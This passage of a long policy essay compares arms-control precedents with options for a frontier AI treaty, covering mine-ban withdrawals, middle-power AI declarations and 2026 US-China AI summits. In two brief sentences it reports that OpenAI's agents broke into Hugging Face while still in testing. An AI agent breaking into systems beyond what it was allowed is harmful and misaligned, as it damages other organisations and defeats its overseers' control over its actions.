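These exits are hard to reconcile with the stigma argument because the military case for leaving was weak, at least by the armed forces' own earlier accounts. Latvia's army assessed the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving, and its commander said that more modern and efficient weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no need to withdraw, and Finland's forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as critical. All five governments had also belonged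 to the community that was supposed to enforce the stigma. They had voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty and had condemned Russia's mines.

Leaving also drew little criticism. At least 22 of the 166 parties expressed deep concern, and ICBL-CMC describes the public reaction of the other parties as "relatively muted". Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt warned in the Último Segundo article that other parties might also leave in extreme situations.

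Ukraine couldn't leave the Mine Ban Treaty so easily. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) explains that a state at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war ends. The drafters meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to break it. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. Roman Kostenko, a member of its parliament, argued that Ukraine could not stay bound while its enemy had no restrictions. Ukraine remains in the treaty on paper but has continued to make and use mines.

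Lebanon, by contrast, had long cited its security situation as the reason for staying out, but it joined during a war, on 1 May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). That brought membership to 162. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign, says the withdrawals and the new production "do not define the treaty". She is right that most members have stayed, but few of them face an army that uses mines. The real test of the treaty is whether those that do will stay.

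### Taking autonomous weapons down the same road

Human Rights Watch wrote its 2022 history to persuade governments to move autonomous weapons out of the CCW. It argued that the earlier processes had worked because participants shared a purpose, decided by vote, set an early deadline, and made room for campaigners and smaller states. The CCW did not reliably offer any of these conditions. States could start an independent process, as Canada and Norway had, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate.

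Some governments had told the organisation privately that they feared appearing to sabotage the CCW talks. It replied that both tracks could run at once and that the parties had called the CCW "an appropriate framework", which did not rule out others. It also answered doubts about the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN by pointing out that the Mine Ban Treaty then had 164 parties and the CCW 126.

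The more serious objection is that if states that build these weapons, such as the United States, Russia and Israel, stay out, a treaty might bind mostly governments that would never have fielded autonomous weapons on any scale. Human Rights Watch replied that users and producers did join the earlier treaties, that the absence of opponents allowed stronger rules, and that a strong treaty influences even states outside it by stigmatizing the weapons.

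The first answer is the best of the three. Thirty-six parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had once produced mines, so the ban also bound many states that had something to give up. A treaty on autonomous weapons that bound Europe's arms makers would matter even without the great powers. But many European governments are now rearming against Russia, and Kostenko's complaint about one-sided limits would be stronger for a weapon that armies value more than mines. The second answer, strong rules, helps only if the states that matter accept them, and stronger rules may deter hesitant producers.

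Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise. A landmine is easy to recognise, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or the software chose the target, so campaigners would find it harder to name offenders than they do with mines. A treaty could still settle definitions and give the absent powers a text to join later, though it would probably change little about how those powers fight in the short term.

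Supporters have enough states to start negotiating. By September 2026, more than 70 had said they were ready, about as many as met in Ottawa in 1996 and well above the 46 that launched the cluster munitions process. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution in a General Assembly committee, and the International Committee of the Red Cross read it as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews.

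Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on an AI weapons treaty before the November review conference (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The group has experienced organisers, since every member except Panama had served in the core group of at least one of the three earlier treaties. Yet they proposed 25 days of talks inside the CCW, where any party could block the result.

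Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said in September that her country "stands ready to work with all states willing" to negotiate (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). She was urging the CCW to act, not offering to lead a separate process. When the conference ended without a negotiating mandate, Løvold wrote that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, but he named no government that planned to.

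No government appears to have announced a separate process in the first days after the conference. The CCW's new mandate, which runs to 2028, gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. But it is too early to conclude much from the lack of an announcement, because although Norway announced its process on the day the CCW failed, Canada took five months.

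## Whether a coalition without the United States and China could bind frontier AI

States that want a frontier AI treaty could copy the method of the landmine ban. A coalition of middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, could set a deadline, write a text and leave the United States and China to join when they liked. The argument that such a treaty would restrain frontier AI has four premises:

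1. Willing states can agree on a text quickly.
2. Together they control something that the leading states or companies need.
3. Withholding it, or attaching conditions to it, changes how those companies develop AI.
4. The United States and China join later, or at least follow the rules in practice.

The landmine ban made its members' own people safer even without the great powers. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would protect its members much less. If Iceland, Kenya and Moldova promise never to train a frontier model, they give up almost nothing, and a model trained in California is as dangerous to their citizens as before. The expected gains from staying out are also larger than they were for landmines. An army without antipersonnel mines can use other weapons, but a government that expects frontier AI to bring growth and military strength may see no substitute.

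On the other hand, frontier AI has only a few leading developers, most of them in two countries, and they need huge numbers of customers and chips and huge amounts of electricity. A coalition would have to influence perhaps a dozen companies, whereas anyone with a workshop can make a landmine. A middle-power treaty therefore depends much more than the landmine ban did on pressure from outside those two countries.

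### The September Call

Middle powers did agree on something quickly in 2026. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, took ten minutes to answer his message and join, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published the result. The text, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

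- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

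Reports differ on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names, including two from Finland (Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo) and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The other signatories and Finland's two represent 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

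The Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) mistakenly gives 22 countries instead of 22 leaders, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) probably counts the EU as a country. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the correct total but calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, although Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are also involved.

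The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). India, Japan and South Korea were also absent. The Call is only a political declaration and sets no capability thresholds. It also doesn't ask for a slowdown, although Støre said at the launch that development had to proceed at a pace that let people keep control of it.

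In late October, leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Experts from interested states will now study possible international mechanisms. The group is growing, though attending a meeting does not mean a country will sign.

The speed is weak evidence of how fast these governments could agree on a treaty. They asked companies to accept testing and the UN to explore an institution, but took on hardly any burdens themselves. They also set no deadline, unlike the states that launched the cluster munitions process. States' willingness to agree quickly will be tested only when someone proposes a text that obliges Germany to fine a company or the Netherlands to stop an export.

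### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together around 50 leaders, company executives and researchers. Several governments and companies then endorsed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies committed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories also said they would work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders could compare models.

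The counts vary here too. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven participating companies and reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Later in November, Macron gave a figure of 18 heads of state and government, which may include later signatures because the declaration stayed open.

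Unlike the September Call, the Paris Call has signatures from American companies that build frontier models, which shows that a coalition can get promises from those companies without their government. But Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed when BetaKit reported on the launch, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

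Macron's later idea of making market access depend on accepting the principles would penalize those who refused. It would need legislation, and in practice the condition would have to be European rather than French, because companies sell AI models across the EU's single market under the AI Act, the bloc's common AI law. The principles would also have to become much more precise, because a customs officer or a court cannot enforce a promise to share warnings better.

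### Who would lead a coalition

Canada is the most discussed candidate to lead such a coalition. At Davos in early 2026, Carney called for middle powers to work together against greater powers, and he has since proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. In June, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss a coalition that Canada might lead. One adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser thought Canada lacked the right bargaining chips and needed a coalition to obtain them. But Carney is not committed to excluding the United States, and he reportedly agreed that same week that it could lead an AI coalition.

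Norway and Finland have done more of the organising so far, and Norway launched the cluster munitions process. Britain has technical expertise in its AI Security Institute and will chair the G20 in 2027. But the G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a poor place to negotiate without them.

None of these governments has attached a draft treaty to its proposal. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, wrote with researchers from several European institutions. It calls for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, so it is a plan for building AI together rather than an agreement to limit it.

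Some governments see the two aims as complementary. Finland and Estonia wrote to other EU members in November that investment in European frontier models was a foundation of Europe's influence over AI, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. A coalition with its own frontier developer would have something to give up in a bargain and would suffer less if Washington cut off access to American models. But the developer would also be another competitor in the race the treaty was supposed to restrain, and it could gain domestic supporters who opposed any limit.

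### What the coalition could withhold

**Market access.** Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The EU already has a version of this power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or make them withdraw a model from the market.

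Conditions on market access affect companies that want European customers, but they mainly govern what those companies sell there. A developer can still train a model and use it internally or sell it elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing the agents. To prevent such an incident, a treaty would have to make market access depend on how a company trains and tests all its models, including those it never sells in the coalition's markets. The coalition's inspectors would then need to enter American data centres, and the US government could refuse. Exclusion is also a weak threat against Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

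In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American technology companies. His administration could also cut off access to American models. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, and the company took them offline on 12 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The government cited a security concern, not a trade dispute, but the order showed how quickly it could act.

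Such a cut-off would hurt Europe badly. Europe depends on outside suppliers for computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software, according to a briefing note for EU leaders described in InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Macron responded that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could switch it off at any moment, as reported in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. That is a good argument about the next decade, but it doesn't help a hospital or bank that relies on an American model today.

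Washington could also divide the coalition by offering favours. In June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. If joining the scheme depended on good relations with Washington, each government would have a reason to leave it to others to confront Washington.

A coalition without the United States and China could restrict AI training directly by limiting the supply of chips and the equipment used to make them, even if a developer did not want to sell anything in Europe. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on optics from the German company Zeiss. Japanese companies supply important chemicals and tools, South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory in AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips themselves.

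A ban on new machines would work slowly, though, because existing factories and installed chips would keep running. Refusing spare parts and maintenance would have an effect sooner, but it would also disrupt the supply of chips for phones, cars and the coalition's own data centres. The Netherlands has already used part of its leverage over China, because it has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there. To put pressure on American developers, the coalition would mostly have to cut off TSMC, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its security. South Korea did not sign the September Call, and Taiwan could not easily join a treaty between states that mostly do not recognise it.

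The United States and China could each retaliate against the Netherlands. ASML gets the light sources for its machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could stop production. China did retaliate in 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. It blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, carmakers warned of shortages, and within two months the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

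A government can license and inspect data centres on its territory and cut their power, so coalition members could apply a treaty's training rules to any company that builds there. Norway has cheap hydropower, the United Arab Emirates has money and energy, and both signed the Call. But Miailhe estimates that three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. If that is roughly right, an American developer that disliked the rules could train at home and use foreign sites only to serve customers. Countries with strict rules might lose investment to their neighbours. American export controls on advanced chips also let the US government decide whether many foreign data centres get the hardware they need.

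**Shared testing rules.** If coalition members accepted one another's tests, a developer could pass a single evaluation and sell in all their markets, which would give it a reason to cooperate. In a modest start, UK and Norwegian ministers committed in November to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes on security, testing and evaluation, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Common tests are the least likely option to provoke retaliation because companies benefit from them. They are also the least binding, since a developer can withhold a model from testing unless failing or skipping the test would shut it out of a market.

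### Whether pressure would change how companies develop AI

The EU offers the best evidence so far. When it published a voluntary code in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused but kept operating in Europe. Access to a large market seems to be enough to get companies to accept paperwork and risk assessments. It is much less clear that market access could get a company to abandon a training run, because doing so might cost the company more than losing the market. For example, a developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the coalition's market and expected its next model to double its total revenue would lose money by obeying.

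A coalition would have more success if it pushed companies towards something they already wanted. Several American developers have asked for global rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. An advocate at the Ottawa meeting said that people working on frontier models were worried about the pace and wanted middle powers to step up. A rule that binds all competitors may suit a company that would not slow down on its own. But public requests for rules are easy to make, and companies may withdraw their support if a rule hurts them.

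Companies also cannot promise to do what their government forbids. If the US government told a developer to continue a training run for military reasons, the threat of losing European customers would hardly matter, and the same is true of a Chinese state laboratory under similar orders. Market pressure could plausibly lead to better testing, incident reports and access for evaluators, but on its own it is unlikely to produce a cap on training.

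### Whether the United States and China would join later

Trump told the UN in September that the United States would refuse any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, argued against new structures of global governance. According to reporter.gr, many analysts doubt that a global standards body would have much effect without both the United States and China, and the countries pushing hardest for rules mostly consume AI made elsewhere. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, similarly says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the brakes "sit with a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host ...".

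Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on undisturbed. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. For European governments, this is mostly an argument about what to do first. Enforcing the AI Act would show whether they are willing to accept the consequences of confronting American companies, and a treaty that depends on market access would achieve little if they were not.

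Supporters can reply that a coalition could be useful to the great powers later even if they don't join at the start. If an accident or a change of government made Washington and Beijing willing to negotiate, a ready text and a founding group with trained evaluators would save months or years of work. Bennett's finding that successful arms control treaties usually followed long preparation supports this. But having a text ready rarely makes states want a treaty. The United States, Russia and China have been able to join the landmine ban since 1997 and have not done so.

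Even if the United States and China were willing to join, they would reopen a treaty they had not written. Drafters could limit the disruption by putting definitions, testing methods and incident reporting in annexes that new parties could adopt without accepting the rest. They could also include a cap on training that applied only once both countries had joined. Middle powers would then avoid handicapping their own developers for nothing, and the United States and China would know in advance what the others would accept.

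A coalition could probably have influence soonest by defining terms. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) urges India to help define an AI "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the United States and China settle both definitions between themselves. It argues that the two powers' rivalry for markets gives countries like India some leverage. A coalition would be harder to ignore if it had already used its definitions in real incident reports rather than only publishing them, and it could start using them without waiting for a treaty.

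## An agreement that starts between the United States and China

The United States and China could write the first version of a treaty themselves, rather than being asked to join a text that other governments wrote. They would agree on what to limit, how to check each other's compliance, and what happens if one cheats. They would then open the text for others to sign, or bring a joint draft to a larger forum. Because so much of the world's AI computing capacity is in these two countries, a deal between them would cover most of what a compute treaty needs to cover. But this approach can work only if both governments want a deal.

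### How Washington and Moscow did it

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending all nuclear tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The talks stalled over inspection. Instruments of the time couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand from about twenty visits a year to seven, while Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered two or three.

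A ban that left out underground tests would need no site visits, because an explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. The Americans and British proposed such a ban in August 1962, and the Soviets rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis then gave both leaders a reason to show they could agree on something. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban without underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three delegations initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. They opened it to all states on 8 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. About a hundred other countries signed within months.

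Negotiators finished the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days in Moscow, but they were working from a 1962 draft and had almost five years of talks behind them. They also left out underground testing, the hardest part to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, all of them underground.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, took longer. The United States proposed a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union proposed another a month later. The main dispute was over a planned NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet government feared would give West Germany a share in controlling the weapons. The Americans dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva. They left the article on inspection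 blank because they still disagreed about it, and added the text in January 1968.

The other committee members won some changes in those months. The new draft included a duty to negotiate on disarmament, which Mexico had asked for, and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it entered into force in March 1970.

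The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) remained between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Johnson proposed talks on missiles in January 1967, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed them until November 1969. The delegations then argued about whether to limit only defences against missiles or the missiles as well. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, worked out a compromise in private, which their governments announced in May 1971. A year later, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers.

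### What made the last phase short

In all three cases, two or three governments did the decisive bargaining. A frontier AI deal between Washington and Beijing would also have the advantage of few parties. But the Cold War governments owned the weapons they were limiting, whereas private companies do most frontier AI work in both countries. A president who agreed to a limit would still have to impose it on those companies.

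The negotiators also kept the subject narrow and chose what to limit largely by what they could check. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not show, and both sides went on adding them. Each side could check compliance with the test ban and SALT I on its own, without entering the other's territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did need inspectors, and the inspection article was the last one the two powers settled, although it applied only to states without nuclear weapons.

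Satellite verification is the part of nuclear arms control that fits AI worst. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The United States and China could quickly agree to limit something visible, such as the size of new sites, but that might fail to restrict what they cared about, as the freeze on missile launchers did. To limit training itself, they would probably need some access to each other's facilities, the issue that held up the nuclear test ban for years.

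Probably the most important condition was that the leaders wanted an agreement. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted much the same proposal that Moscow had rejected ten months earlier. His view of the deal had changed, though the technology hardly had.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The summit produced few major new deals, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The following week, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). This dialogue would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Biden administration held one round, in Geneva in May 2024.

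According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the planned talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The White House published the American account of the summit as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passages of the fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about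 incidents.

In a one-page statement with few details, China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round on 10 November to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would help prepare for a treaty, because the two governments could not agree on what level of capability is dangerous without first agreeing on how to measure it.

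Relations were less friendly in the days before the November summit. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings, according to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA (2026). The next day the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which Chinese entities had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

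Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that both of them favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

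Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Trump says he doesn't expect Putin to attend Florida G20 summit*, a 4 December Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. By then, neither government had announced an AI agreement for them to sign at the summit.

### Where the two accounts differ

The military understanding appears only in the American account. In the official Chinese report on the Shenzhen talks, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report contains nothing about military decisions, minimum guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding is not in any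 written statement released after the talks either.

Bessent's account could still be accurate. "Human control" could cover military decisions, and Xi may have said more in the meeting than his officials published. But when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, China's own summary of the meeting repeated the point. The 2026 understanding would cover far more operations, which may be why Beijing is more careful about it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US government has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

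The two sides also differ over what to call the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's report on Shenzhen still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty would have to define what it covers. To most researchers, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people, which is a much narrower category than AI.

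The more serious difference is over the purpose of the talks. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. Both statements are vague enough to be compatible, but Trump's would leave very little to negotiate.

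### What they did not agree

None of the three summits produced a limit on training or deployment, a compute threshold, or inspection rights. The governments also did not announce a negotiating mandate. The understanding on military decisions is not a treaty under the Vienna Convention because it is not in writing.

Even the incident channel was not working in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA, and communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed on 20 June 1963 and had running ten weeks later, on 30 August. A delay of seven or eight weeks is not alarming by that standard.

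But the hotline was a teleprinter link that either leader could use for anything, so nobody had to define an emergency. The AI channel is supposed to carry warnings about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company, and the two governments have published nothing that settles whether Washington would have had to inform Beijing.

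A closer precedent is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, during the SALT talks. It obliged each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. SALT I followed eight months later. A working AI channel could likewise come early in talks that later produce limits. But by September 1971 the two delegations had been negotiating limits for almost two years, while as of 2026 nobody has started negotiating limits on AI.

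### Why both governments resist a slowdown

Trump's main reason is the American lead, which he put in September at a year to eighteen months, or two years by some accounts. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American technology to China. In Shenzhen he added that global regulation would destroy the technology's potential, which he called almost completely good. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

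These arguments are good ones against slowing down alone, but they are weaker against a limit that binds both countries, because a verified cap would leave the United States ahead. American officials could support the test ban in 1963 partly because they thought their country was ahead in nuclear weapons and would stay ahead. To oppose a mutual cap on these grounds, Trump would have to believe that China would cheat successfully, or that the American lead will keep growing and be worth more than the reduction in risk. He may well believe both, but he has mostly argued as though any slowdown would be one-sided.

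Whether China opposes a slowdown is harder to establish, because the bluntest claim that it does comes from Trump. Since 2023, China's official position has been that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and that nobody should use technological monopolies or exclusive groups to hold others back. A cap at the current level would keep China in second place while American chip controls stayed in force, so Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse one unless it gets something in return. Chinese commentators argue that more American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

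China would most likely ask for chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needs to stop the spiral of export controls. The United States could offer easier access to chips in exchange for limits on how both countries use them. But Washington would hand over the hardware first and rely on verification afterwards, and Bessent treats the controls and the safety talks as separate matters. China's demand for the chips it can already buy also seems limited. Bessent says it has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that the US government will license for sale there.

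Some signs point the other way. The two governments had no AI dialogue in the spring but agreed on an incident channel in September, and at Shenzhen they promised an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump rejected new guardrails in September but was talking about minimum ones in November. Xi has called for human control at the last two summits.

Pressure inside the United States is growing too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, responded that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Republicans suffered setbacks in that month's midterm elections, but Trump has two years left in office, and Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to impose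 a pause.

I put more weight on the chip rules than on the friendly statements, because both sides give something up under the rules. The summits suggest that Washington and Beijing want to avoid accidents and misunderstandings while they compete. That is a plausible basis for notification and shared testing within months, but not yet for a cap.

### The objection from everyone else

Other countries worry that the United States and China would write rules to suit themselves. In India, The Tribune has warned against a US-China duopoly over AI rules. Washington's handling of the G20 in 2026 gives this concern some support. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the group's agenda and that sources described the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents.

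The Cold War agreements give the critics better evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and put the other members under inspection. India called this discriminatory, never joined and built a bomb. China denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and it tested its first weapon fifteen months after the Moscow talks. France also refused to sign. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980. Leaving capable states out of the drafting probably made them less willing to join.

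Supporters of the bilateral route can reply that a treaty doesn't bind a state that has not consented to it, so a deal between the United States and China would at first restrict only those two countries. If the deal capped training, people in India or Kenya would be safer without their governments giving up anything. A negotiation among 190 states might be fairer, but it could take far longer and still need American and Chinese signatures.

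This reply works for a treaty that limits the two leaders, but not for one that lets them carry on and stops others from catching up, for example by allowing existing frontier developers to keep training while both governments deny chips to newcomers. The two countries dominate the supply of AI computing power, so they could pressure outsiders without asking for their consent. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, also gives the two countries a special place on a council, though it would stop their own frontier training as well.

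Other governments would have the most influence between the first joint draft and the final text, as Mexico did in 1967. To use that influence, they would need to decide what they wanted before the draft appeared and have something the two powers needed. The United States and China would want broad membership, because a developer that faced a cap at home could otherwise move to a country outside the treaty. In return for joining, countries with cheap power and room for data centres could ask for access to AI services, a role in inspections or a fixed date for reviewing the terms.

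## How long a frontier AI treaty would take

Treaties that entered into force did so between three months and seventeen years after talks began. The table gives durations in months, measured from the start of formal talks or, for the fast-track treaties, from the launch of the process. For agreements between two or three states, signing or initialling the text counts as adoption. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

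| Type | Agreement | Talks to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| Fast-track | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Fast-track | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 6 | 42 | 49 |
| Consensus | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | 150 | 56 | 205 |
| Consensus, then a majority vote | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 32 | Not in force after 30 years | None |
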